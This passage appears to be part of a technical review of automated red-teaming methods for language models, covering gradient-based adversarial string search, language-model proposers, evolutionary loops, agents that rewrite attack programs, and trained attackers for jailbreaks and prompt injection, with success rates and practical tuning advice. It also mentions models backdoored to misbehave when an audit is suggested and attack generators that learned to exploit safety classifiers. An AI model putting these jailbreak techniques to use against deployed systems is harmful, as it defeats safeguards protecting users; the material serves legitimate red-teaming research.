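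The success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 71% for targets of up to 10 tokens to under 10% for targets of more than 22. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the input mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, because each later token also depends on the text before it. Lengthening the input from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%, but it also increases the number of positions to search by half.

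The strings look like gibberish but are not random. One that produced a sentence about a footballer contained the words "Wikipedia" and "Ball" among fragments of code and other languages. The strings are also fragile. Removing a single token cut the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%.

The search works with token numbers, but a user types characters, which the model may split into different tokens. A string can therefore work during the search and fail when someone pastes it into the chat window. The program should convert each result to text and back to tokens, then test it again before counting it as a successful attack.

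In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined optimised strings across 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark near the end. Ordinary sentences showed the same pattern, but the optimised strings differed in using tokens that are rare in the training data. They also produced distinctive activity inside the models, and a simple classifier could tell them from ordinary text using only a few internal measurements.

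For red-teaming, this limits what we can conclude from a failure found by gradient search. The failure proves that the model can be made to give an unsafe reply, but no ordinary user would type such a string by accident, and a developer could detect many of these strings.

The results also depend on one model's weights. Xu and colleagues optimised strings on Vicuna-7B and tried them on four commercial models, all now old. Strings from the original algorithm worked on 30% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% or fewer for the other three. Their method reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but no more than 8% on the others. Zou and colleagues had earlier reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using strings optimised on several open models together. They suspected the strings transferred well because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output.

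A tester should run the search on the exact version of the model being tested. After an update, strings found on the old version may stop working, even if a new search would succeed just as often.

### What newer variants changed

The original algorithm gives all positions an equal chance of being changed, but some variants are more selective. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 steps of a search and found that the best changes usually replaced tokens whose own slope was positive, a sign that they were hurting the score. Its method changes only those tokens, to avoid running forward passes on the others.

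Xu and colleagues changed the shortlist to first keep the tokens whose direction best matches the downhill direction, then favour larger steps among them. This fixes the ranking problem in the two-candidate example above. The change alone raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of 5%, so the test may have covered only 20 requests, in which case the gain would be two requests. A change to the score then raised the rate from 65% to 100%, which again suggests that the score matters more than the choice of tokens.

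*Claudini* makes the broadest comparison, testing 33 earlier methods with the same computing budget. Its random targets are useful for comparing searches because they have no meaning for a method to exploit. The table shows the average loss on Qwen2.5-7B for the targets used in development and for new ones.

| Method | Development targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, standard settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
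| Same method, tuned settings | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best design by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The winning design mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings. It builds on a method that lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually narrows the mixture to a single token, so it isn't limited to swapping one token at a time. The random changes for escaping dead ends were among the agents' few new ideas, but the best design that used them lowered the loss only to 0.37.

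These figures measure how well each method lowers a loss, and a lower loss often doesn't produce more failures, as the previous section showed. They do show how tuning can distort a comparison. Tuning alone cut the loss of the best earlier method by more than half, so a new variant can look like a large improvement just because its inventors tuned it and left the older method at its standard settings.

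## Choosing and instructing the language model that proposes

Gradient search can only improve an existing input. The proposer supplies these inputs, and its usefulness depends on which language model is used, what its prompt contains, and what information it receives about earlier attempts.

### Kinds of proposer

*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) classifies proposals by how many earlier candidates they start from: none (generation), one (mutation), or several (recombination). Red-teaming also uses proposers trained specifically for the task, and agents that edit the search program instead of individual inputs.

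| Proposer | Cost per proposal | Feedback it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted writer, starting from a description of the behaviour | One short call | None |
| Rewriter of one parent | One call; the prompt includes the parent | The parent's score, the target model's reply, the judge's comments |
| Combiner of several parents | One call; the prompt grows with each parent | The choice of parents, and their scores if the prompt gives them |
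| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | One or more calls, after expensive training | Rewards during training; replies and scores during the search |
| Agent that edits the search program | A long session per edit, but each edit affects many inputs | Success rates by method and target model, sample replies, the judges' reasons |

In the limerick test, a prompted writer would receive only an instruction to ask for limericks in varied ways. A rewriter would also receive one earlier request and its result. A combiner would receive several of the best requests and write another like them.

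Brandenberger and colleagues constructed a problem in which a search with too few generations, too few mutations or too few recombinations can't get close to the best achievable result. This proves that dropping one kind isn't always safe, though not that red-teaming needs all three. They also analysed a simple model that shows what makes a rewriter valuable. A new candidate has a quality drawn from a standard normal distribution, and rewriting a candidate of quality *x* gives one of quality

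$$x'=\mu x+\sigma Z,$$

where *Z* is standard normal noise. If *μ* is below 1, rewrites on average lose part of what made the parent good. The best quality after *n* proposals then grows only as √(2 ln *n*)/*α*, where *α* is the smaller of 1 and (1 − *μ*)/*σ*. With *μ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, 1,000 proposals reach a quality of about 7, and 10,000 reach about 9. If *μ* is 1, a search that always rewrites its best candidate gains about 0.4 per proposal, or about 400 after 1,000. Red-teaming scores have a ceiling, so no real search grows like this, but a rewriter that keeps the parent's strengths clearly has a large advantage.

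### Combining several parents

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to combine candidates. The program picks a few parents, lists them one per line and has a language model continue the list, with each new line being a child. The prompt needs no instructions on how to combine the parents, because a language model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt.

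The first test of this method used strings of six zeros and ones. Three parents were enough for the model to produce valid new strings reliably. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model more often copied a parent. Children resembled their parents. When the parents were all close to 111111, the children were closer to 111111 than to 000000. As the number of parents grew, the model's probabilities for each digit approached the frequencies among the parents. The method therefore resembles an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, an older kind of search that fits a probability model to good candidates and samples new ones from it.

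In another test, the candidates were prompts for an image generator, scored by how red, green or blue the image was. Language-model crossover clearly beat one-point crossover, which cuts two texts and joins the pieces. Without a line describing the task, the two methods did about equally well. A model that wrote prompts from the description alone, with no parents, soon stopped improving, and a random selection of human-written prompts eventually overtook it.

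A combiner can also produce several children per call. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted as Black-Box Evolutionary Optimizers* (Zhao, Cheong and Wen, 2025) compares how many tokens are needed to process candidates separately and to send the whole population at once. With 30 candidates, one round of crossover and mutation on the whole population avoids repeating the instructions about 43 times. If the instructions take 500 tokens, that saves about 21,500 tokens per round. But longer outputs can go wrong in more ways, such as containing too few candidates.

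### Training an attacker

Reinforcement learning can train a proposer by rewarding it for each failure it finds. In the largest published example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the target model reads, such as a web page. The training took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker can test drafts on the target model before submitting one. It receives the target model's full response, comments from judges and often the token probabilities. An attack that breaks the rules of the test earns no reward, which discourages cheating.

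*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on goals stated in plain language and gave the highest reward only to successful attacks in the right format. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training against a fairly strong target model produced attacks that worked better on other models. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker trained against one model found failures in six others, while the untrained version found none in five of them. Training an attacker can therefore be worthwhile for a tester who has many models to test.

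Some of the benefit doesn't require training. Wallace and colleagues gave an ordinary prompted model a fixed number of queries to the target model. The prompted model succeeded more often when it had access to the results of its earlier attempts than when it made each attempt independently, and the gap widened as the number of queries allowed increased.

### What good proposers do during a search

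A model that writes good answers on its own may still be poor at improving existing ones. For *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary algorithm. They used eight tasks, two of each kind: planning short routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. For each task, every model started from the same population and produced ten children in each of 30 generations. With two runs per model on each task, the experiment took about 72,000 calls and cost about $500, or 0.7 cents per call.

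They compared the final score with several measures:

- Zero-shot performance is the model's best score when it answers the task directly, without a search.
- Novelty is a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier candidate.
- Breakthrough rate is the share of generations that improve on the best score so far.
- Local refinement rate is the share of valid children that score better than their parents.
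- Parent–child distance is how far children are, on average, from their parents in meaning or behaviour.

The table shows how well these measures predicted the final score across 119 model-task pairs. A coefficient of 0.45 means that a pair one standard deviation above average on the measure had a final score about 0.45 standard deviations higher.

| Measures in the regression | Coefficients | Variance explained |
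|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |
| Zero-shot performance | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| Zero-shot performance; parent–child distance | 0.23; −0.33 | 20.4% |
| Zero-shot performance; parent–child distance; local refinement rate | 0.14 (not significant); −0.02 (not significant); 0.53 | 36.7% |

Larger edits were associated with worse results, but the association disappeared once the regression included the refinement rate. This suggests that large edits hurt results because they are less likely to improve on the parent. The best optimisers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region, while weaker ones kept moving between distant regions.

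In a second regression, on single generations, novelty helped more when the population was more concentrated. The estimated effect of one extra standard deviation of novelty on the breakthrough measure was 0.16 when the population's spread was one standard deviation below average, 0.07 when it was average, and −0.02 when it was one standard deviation above.

Part of this result is close to automatic, because all runs of a task began with the same candidates. A run could finish high only by improving, so runs that improved often would tend to finish higher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues got better evidence by pairing a good refiner with a poor one of similar zero-shot performance and letting the poor one write a growing share of the children. Results fell steadily in route planning and bin packing, but the decline was smaller and less consistent in prompt writing, the task closest to red-teaming.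 Swapping models may have changed other things besides the refinement rate.

The results for individual models are useful for choosing a proposer, even though all the models are now old. Mistral-24B had a lower average zero-shot score than GPT-4o (42.8 against 53.3 out of 100) but finished higher (81.6 against 77.4). DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation but finished at 75.3, behind both. A tester who chose by leaderboard or by the first proposals would have missed the best optimiser, so testers should measure the refinement rate directly.

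### How capable the proposer should be

A proposer's general ability matters in red-teaming, especially relative to the target model's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of proposer and target model, using four published methods and up to 25 attempts per behaviour. It measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable proposers succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science questions, possibly because persuasion draws on similar knowledge.

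For a proposer with exam score *a* and a target model with exam score *t*, their median fit for the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})\approx1.73\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)]-0.79,$$

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Two equally capable models give a success rate of about 31%. A proposer scoring 50% against a target model scoring 70% gives about 9%, and the reverse gives about 66%. Individual target models can be far from this line. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than their exam scores predicted, and a specially trained attacker may do better than its own score suggests.

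Panfilov and colleagues also varied the judge inside the search while keeping the same two proposers. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed, but a better judge made it more likely that the top-ranked attempt was a success. A tester who can check all the attempts afterwards should therefore prioritize the proposer over the judge inside the search. This may not hold for a search that runs many generations, where the judge's ranking also determines which inputs become parents.

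### When the proposer's knowledge helps

A language model can use knowledge to choose its changes, while random mutation cannot. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that searches for equations, normally has a language model refine each expression while keeping its useful terms. Replacing this step with random changes to part of the expression made the equations less accurate.

The language model's knowledge has to suit the task. When Meyerson and colleagues searched for equations, a model trained on scientific papers did clearly better than a general model of similar size. When the task was to produce a string with as many 1s as possible, ordinary crossover found the best string in all 20 runs and the language model in 16. By the same reasoning, a language model should help most in red-teaming when the score depends on topic, tone or framing, because it can vary these well, though these experiments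 didn't test that.

The same knowledge can hurt when the edits are too large. In *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024) asked two models to change between 2% and 40% of a program. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes regardless of the amount requested, while GPT-4o came closer to that amount, especially when the prompt included the number of lines it could change. Testers can set similar limits, such as "change one sentence and leave the rest", but should check that the proposer follows them.

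Feedback doesn't always help either. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which presents a genetic algorithm that searches for scientific hypotheses about cancer, also tests a baseline system with and without feedback to the model that writes the hypotheses. Feedback lowered the baseline's two scores by only 0.017 and 0.010, while repeating the run without feedback changed them by 0.012 and 0.028. In the genetic algorithm, choosing parents by score instead of at random raised the average quality of the population, but not that of its best member. More detailed feedback has worked better elsewhere. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) showed the proposer more metrics and how much each part of a program contributed to the score. On ten of twelve datasets, it matched the final score of an earlier system, AdaEvolve, after a median of 31 iterations out of 100. For red-teaming, this suggests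 showing the proposer the target model's reply and the judge's reason as well as the score. Such information can still mislead a proposer, as a feature description misled GPT-4o in the experiments by Graham and colleagues.

Proposals can also drift away from the behaviour being tested. Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to make gloomy quotations more positive. When the search moved far from a quotation, it often produced repetitive praise unrelated to the original. In the limerick test, a proposer might gradually turn requests for limericks into requests for any short poem. The target model would comply, and a judge that looks for short rhyming lines might report a failure. To prevent this, the program can restate the original behaviour in every prompt, and the judge can compare each reply with that behaviour instead of with the rewritten request.

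### An agent that edits the search program

In AutoRISE, the proposer changes the method of attack itself. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a single program file that generates attacks. In each cycle:

1. The agent reads the results of the previous cycle and its own notes, and forms a hypothesis about what helped or hurt.
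2. It edits the file.
3. A fixed test program, which the agent can't edit, runs the new version for 300 seconds against the target models.
4. Three judges from different companies assess each reply, and a majority decides.
5. The system keeps the edit if the score rises, and otherwise reverts it.

The score weights the success rate at 0.6 and diversity, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of target models at 0.1 each, so a 5-point rise in the success rate counts as much as a 30-point rise in harm-category coverage. The published pseudocode compares each score with the previous cycle's, even if the system rejected that cycle's edit. The system could therefore keep an edit that scores higher than a rejected version but lower than the one in use. Comparing each score with that of the version in use would prevent this.

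Gautam and colleagues tested how much freedom the agent needs by running 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 at each of three levels. When the agent could change only numerical settings, the average success rate from cycle 18 on was 46%. When it could also add new attack templates, the rate was 64%, and with full control of the program it was 79%. The best single cycles reached 55%, 83% and 85%, respectively. The experiment covered only one target model, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

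For its main comparison, AutoRISE collected 200 successful prompts from a run against four models and tried them on five others. Their success rate averaged 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for the strongest of eight existing prompt sets. The existing sets were fixed and not adapted to any target model, so this doesn't show that AutoRISE beats other searches given the same budget. The same three judges helped select the 200 prompts and then scored them, which favours prompts that exploit the judges' shared errors.

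Much of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of two models in the original run. It had a success rate of 88%, against 37% for the strongest existing set. Without it, the average gain is 8.5 points (28.0% against 19.5%).

This run and a second one against two more resistant models cost $115.85 together, with more than half of the spending going to the judges. Each recorded success cost about 7 cents in the first run and 29 cents in the second. But when Gautam and colleagues repeated the prompts from the second run, only about 29% worked again on one of its target models and 43% on the other. Testers should therefore rerun the prompt behind each recorded success several times before counting it.

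### A short trial before the search

Before a long search, the tester can compare possible proposers in a trial of a few hundred proposals. The tester picks 20 parents and has each model write ten children for every parent, using the same instructions. Some parents should come from late in an earlier search, because improvements become rarer as a search goes on. A trial using only parents that are easy to improve would overstate how often a model's proposals improve on their parents.

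To measure validity, the program counts the proposals that the search can use. Zhao and colleagues list 15 kinds of error in model-written candidates, including wrong formats and children identical to their parents. For red-teaming, the tester should add two kinds to this list, commentary around the input and refusals by the proposer. A later section discusses refusals. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) sends an invalid candidate back to the model with the reason, up to five times. If the search will retry this way, the trial should too, and should include the retries in the cost.

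The program measures how closely each child is related to its parent by how much of the parent changed, and a person reads about 30 children to check that they still test the same behaviour as their parents. If the instructions set an edit size, the tester can compare the actual change with the requested one, as Yin and colleagues did.

The **improvement rate** is the share of valid children that score higher than their parents. If the score varies between runs, an unchanged copy of a parent would outscore the parent about half the time by chance. The tester should therefore score parents and children several times and count only gains larger than the usual variation. Parents chosen for their high scores also need fresh scores, since some scored high by chance.

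**Cost.** The useful figure is the cost per improvement, including the target model and the judge:

$$\text{cost per improvement}=\frac{c_p+v\,c_e}{v\,r},$$

where *c<sub>p</sub>* is the cost of a proposal, *c<sub>e</sub>* the cost of evaluating it, *v* the valid share and *r* the improvement rate. Suppose evaluation costs 2 cents. A model that costs 1 cent per proposal, with 95% valid and 12% of those improving, costs about 25 cents per improvement. One that costs 0.2 cents, with 80% valid and 6% improving, costs about 38 cents. The model with the more expensive calls is the better buy. But 200 proposals can barely distinguish improvement rates of 12% and 6%, so close results call for a larger trial.

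The tester should measure all this from the scores rather than ask the proposer how well it is doing. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had three models search for a hidden word in a game that ranks every guess by its similarity to the answer. The models overstated their chance of a guess in the top 100 by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Their stated confidence was somewhat more useful for telling good guesses from bad ones. Replacing the explanations they passed on to later proposals with unrelated text or filler had no detectable effect on the results.

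For a combined search, the trial should also record each child's score after a short gradient search. The models in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues had to make small improvements themselves, but here the gradient search can make them. A proposer that makes larger changes might be more useful than you'd expect from its own improvement rate, though the study didn't test this.

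## Joining proposals and gradient search in one loop

Once the proposer and the gradient search both work, the tester has to decide when each one runs. The proposer can write the starting texts and then stop. It can share a pool of inputs with the gradient search, or rewrite that pool at intervals. The tester can also train the proposer on the search's results, so that later proposals are better.

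Most careful comparisons of these arrangements score an input by how strongly it activates an internal feature of the target model. Activation can be measured for every input, while unsafe replies may be rare and hard to judge. But a method that is good at activating features may not find more failures.

### Proposals as starting points

The simplest arrangement runs the proposer once:

1. The proposer writes a batch of inputs.
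2. The program scores them and keeps some as starting texts.
3. It adds starting texts from another source, such as random tokens.
4. Gradient search runs separately from each start, and the program collects the results.

Researchers in evolutionary computation call this seeding, or inoculation. *On the Benefits of Inoculation, an Example in Train Scheduling* argues that better starting solutions are among the easiest ways to improve an evolutionary algorithm. It also cites Surry's work on the main risk, early convergence, in which the population settles on one kind of solution before exploring others. Seeding tends to shorten runs and improve their average result, but the best result over many runs often gets worse as the starting population becomes less random.

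Proposed starts can improve the average result while making the best result worse, because similar starts succeed or fail together. Suppose a random start makes the target model fail in 10% of runs. Ten independent random starts then have a 65% chance of finding at least one failure. Now suppose the proposer writes ten near-copies of one idea, which has a 40% chance of working, and all ten runs have the same outcome. Each run is four times as likely to succeed, but the chance of finding at least one failure falls to 40%.

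Whether seeding helps also depends on the problem. *Seeding the Initial Population of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) describes an experiment in which known good solutions made up between 25% and 75% of the starting population. Results improved significantly on the travelling salesman problem (finding a short route through a set of cities), but not on job-shop scheduling.

Choosing seeds by score can start the search in the wrong place. In *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010), selected starting solutions to a scheduling problem scored almost twice as well on average as random ones because they used cheaper shift patterns, but they were no closer to meeting the constraints. A good random spread mattered more. In the limerick test, a tester could make the same mistake by keeping the ten proposals most likely to produce the opening "Here is a limerick".

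As a precaution, searches often start from a mix of constructed and random candidates. *Multiobjective Coverage Path Planning* (2019), which plans inspection routes around large structures, took about 35% of its starting routes from simple circling plans and generated the rest at random. These lessons come from scheduling and route planning and haven't been tested directly on language models, so a tester should try two or three proportions in short runs.

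The insecure-code search by Einstein and colleagues looks for an actual behaviour, starting from seed requests and using small rewrites by a language model instead of gradient search. It takes ten seed requests for each of 25 weaknesses and starts a separate random walk from each request. It discards the first three steps of each walk and samples the next 32. Because the walks are independent, weaknesses that are easy to trigger can't displace the others.

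### Both kinds of change in one pool

ADAPT, developed by Cardoso and colleagues, mixes proposals with gradient steps throughout the run. It searches for ten-token texts that activate an internal feature. The target model's own next-token predictions supply the proposals, so ADAPT has no separate proposer.

1. Three independent beam searches build the starting texts. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the best texts, here 30, extends each with 32 likely next tokens, and again keeps the best. ADAPT also inserts tokens in the middle of texts.
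2. The ten best texts enter the main loop, and each keeps a label for the beam search that produced it. The labels divide the pool into three groups.
3. In each of 25 rounds, a virtual coin toss decides how to change the texts. The program either swaps in tokens from the gradient's top 512 or samples replacements from the model's predictions. Each text gets 32 candidates.
4. Each group keeps two guaranteed places. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its share of them.
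5. A penalty for unreadable text grows as the run goes on.

If the next round needs no backward pass, the program keeps 20 texts instead of 10, since that round takes less compute per text.

The researchers ran ADAPT and three other methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The other methods were gradient search on six texts at once, beam search alone, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), Thompson and colleagues' gradient search with a readability penalty.

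| ADAPT compared with | ADAPT reached a higher activation | The other method did |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 70.4% of features | 29.6% |
| Beam search | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |

The paper reports about 80 seconds per run on one GPU but does not give separate times for each method. According to its settings, gradient search evaluated 9,600 candidates per feature. ADAPT evaluated at least 8,000 in its main loop and thousands more in its beam searches, but needed fewer than half as many backward passes. The methods therefore had roughly similar time budgets but different candidate budgets.

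The two sources of changes seem to complement each other. Gradient search did better on features in the early layers, and beam search did slightly better on features in the last layers.

Cardoso and colleagues didn't test ADAPT with one part removed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the beam search, the mixed changes or the groups. In this comparison, EPO also mixed gradient swaps with tokens from the model's predictions, but it did worse than plain gradient search on 63.2% of features. The researchers attribute this to EPO's selection rule, which quickly filled the pool with small variations of one text, while plain gradient search improved six texts independently. Mixing the two kinds of change may therefore help little unless the search also keeps several lines of candidates separate.

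EPO's readability penalty could also explain part of its loss. When the researchers added such a penalty to plain gradient search, heavier penalties lowered activations. ADAPT avoids most of this drop by applying its penalty late.

Three raters, including one of the researchers, then judged how clearly the texts showed what each of 60 features responds to. ADAPT's texts got significantly higher ratings than those from gradient search, and adding a readability penalty to gradient search made no significant difference.

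### Proposals injected during the run

A proposer can also step in at intervals, when it has some results to work from. Graham and colleagues built two such systems on top of EPO, which maintains a population of texts and scores each with a different weight on readability. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the score is

$$S_\lambda(x)=f(x)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where *f*(*x*) is the feature's activation, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to token *i*, and *λ* is the weight. Suppose one text has an activation of 12 and an average log-probability of −8, and a more readable one has 9 and −4. With *λ* = 0.5, the first text wins by 8 to 7. With *λ* = 1, the second wins by 5 to 4. The population therefore contains both strong gibberish and weaker but readable text.

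EPO-Assist is the loop from the first section, in which GPT-4o rewrites the results of the gradient search every 50 steps. The population here is eight. GPT-4o receives the current texts, ranked by activation, and is told to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, at least one close imitation of the top text, and others that test different guesses about what the feature responds to. It doesn't see a description of the feature here, so a wrong description can't mislead it.

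Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting rewrites only part of each text. It keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, replaces the other tokens, about 20 in a 36-token text. This preserves what the gradient search has found, but it works only when the program can score each token separately.

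The main comparison used 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, with 150 steps from each of three starting texts. Only outputs about as readable as human writing counted. Activations are scaled so that 1 equals the strongest activation recorded for ordinary text, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Average activation | Share of features on which it beat EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
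| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% (47–66%) |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% (51–70%) |
| Gradient search without a readability penalty | 2.11 | 6% (1–12%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% (0–7%) |

The interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%, so its advantage could be due to chance. The gains also depend on which score is maximised. These runs maximised the activation on a single token. When the researchers instead maximised the average activation over the whole text, EPO-Assist and EPO performed about equally, and gradient search without a penalty beat EPO and both of its extensions on most features.

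One gradient step took 1.05 seconds, a call to GPT-4o took 6.8 seconds, and a rewrite by LLaDA took 0.55 seconds. At the intervals above, GPT-4o added about 13% to the running time and LLaDA about 3.5%. A strict comparison would run EPO for extra steps to match the added time.

The proposer's contribution is clearer in the short-story task, which scores the model's next word. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 69% of stories, even though GPT-4o was not given the search's target word. However, EPO-Assist's average improvement was slightly smaller than EPO's (1.65 against 1.80 on the model's internal scale). About 76% of EPO-Assist's outputs were readable enough to count, compared with 40% of EPO's, so much of its advantage probably came from a larger pool of readable texts to choose from.

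With the proposer, the search also took fewer shortcuts that lead to false optima. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word into the text in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. EPO took a different shortcut in a story about a politician's healthcare plan, where the search had to make "rash" a likely description of the plan. It added the word "shingles", which made the model predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

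A proposer can also remove what the gradient search has found while making the text more readable. When Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the texts became more readable, but the average improvement fell from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o had stayed closer to the originals. But among outputs readable enough to count, the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the time. Which proposer is better therefore depends on whether the tester needs readable failures. Both systems pass improved texts to the next round, which is the Lamarckian rule that the next section compares with its Baldwinian alternative.

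None of this shows that injected proposals find more unsafe behaviour. The benchmark includes models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, but it reports those results only for EPO and plain gradient search. One model gave wrong answers whenever a system log suggested an audit, and neither search recovered that trigger. EPO came much closer after the researchers trained a detector for the trigger on the model's internal activity and used the detector's output as the score. The resulting inputs produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the detector required examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for unknown failures wouldn't have.

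*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) reports a 91.6% success rate on Llama-3 when language-model proposals are combined with gradient search, against 58.4% for proposals alone. The budgets appear to have been unequal, because the 58.4% figure came from prompts that other researchers had already generated. The comparison also lacks a run with gradient search alone, so the gain may not come from combining the two. On Llama-2, the combination did worse than the pre-generated prompts, with 24.2% against 31.4%.

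### Training the proposer with gradients

In the arrangements so far, the proposer's weights stay the same. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, used the gradient to train the proposer itself. Their basic method first searches for one input at a time:

1. Each of six token positions holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program draws a weighted mixture of tokens for each position, usually dominated by one token. Unlike a hard choice between tokens, the mixture has a gradient.
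3. The target model writes a four-token reply in the same mixed form.
4. A classifier estimates how safe the reply is. The gradient runs back through the classifier and the target model, and the program adjusts the probabilities to make the reply less safe.

The researchers trained a proposer by having a language model produce the probabilities and using the gradient to update that model's weights. The method needs the target model's weights and a differentiable classifier. It doesn't need a target opening, because the classifier scores the reply directly.

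The target model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. Each method produced 200 inputs, and a larger, independent classifier also judged the replies. The table shows the share of inputs that were distinct and led to an unsafe reply. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Unsafe by the training classifier | Unsafe by the independent classifier | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
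| Direct search | 71% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Direct search with a penalty for unnatural text | 94% | 86% | 2.3 |
| Proposer trained with the gradient | 22% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Proposer trained by reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 5.0 |

The trained proposer found fewer failures than a separate search for each input. It also wrote all its inputs in German, probably because the classifier had seen less German and made more mistakes in it. When the independent classifier judged the replies without the inputs, translating them into English lowered the proposer's success rate from 24% to 19%, so the proposer had partly learned to exploit the classifier.

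Direct search had a similar problem, because some inputs caused the training classifier to rate harmless replies as unsafe. Hiding the input from that classifier raised direct search's success rate from 33% to 42%, as measured by the independent classifier, although the rate was only 24% when the training classifier was shown the input and used for the check.

The comparison with reinforcement learning somewhat favours the gradient methods, because Wichers and colleagues tried 500 to 1,000 settings for each of their own methods and at most 40 for the reinforcement-learning baseline, although each baseline run took longer. On a version of LaMDA trained to be safer, direct search still succeeded with 18% of inputs, compared with 1% for the baseline. They didn't test the gradient-trained proposer on that version.

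### Training the proposer on search results

A proposer can learn from the texts that a search finds, without any gradient from the target model. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, alternated between searching and training:

1. For each request in a training set, the proposer suggests 48 possible next tokens for a text that follows the request.
2. The target model computes how likely each one makes a chosen opening to the reply. The program keeps four partial texts, favouring those with the best scores, and extends them up to 30 tokens.
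3. The program stores the finished texts and gives priority to those that worked or had a low loss.
4. The proposer trains on the stored texts, which makes it more likely to suggest similar ones. The cycle then repeats, ten times in all.

The search needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Early in training, it did worse than AutoDAN, an earlier gradient-based search for readable text, but it caught up as the proposer's suggestions improved.

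After training, the proposer wrote a new input in one or two seconds, while a gradient search for a single request took about 20 minutes. But training took about 16 hours on two GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter target model, roughly the time needed for 50 such searches. A tester with only a few requests would save time by searching for each one separately.

The trained proposer also needed several attempts. On requests it hadn't trained on, its first input succeeded 33.4% of the time against Vicuna-7B, and at least one of ten inputs succeeded 87.5% of the time. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 1.0% and 7.7%. All these rates come from a check for refusal phrases, so they are probably too high. In one case, the added text changed the meaning of a harmful request, and the check counted the model's harmless advice as a success.

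Seeding helped on Llama-2-7B, the harder target. The researchers first trained the proposer on texts found against another model, Vicuna-13B, and then continued training it against Llama-2-7B. The success rate within ten attempts rose from 7.7% to 46.1%. The same preparation made almost no difference on Vicuna-7B. Seeding probably matters more on a resistant model because an untrained proposer finds too few successes there to learn from.

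Paulus and colleagues also put the trained proposer inside AutoDAN. The original search uses the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at a time and typically makes four passes for each new token. With 48 suggestions from the proposer, the search needed one or two passes. In a test with 20 requests, this version succeeded about as often or more, in about a tenth of the time, not counting the time spent training the proposer.

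The researchers conclude that gradients aren't crucial for finding readable inputs, since readability already rules out most tokens. The search still tested every suggestion on the target model, so the result fits the earlier evidence that a rough shortlist can be good enough when the candidates are then evaluated exactly. The result doesn't show that a proposer could replace the gradient in a search for unreadable strings.

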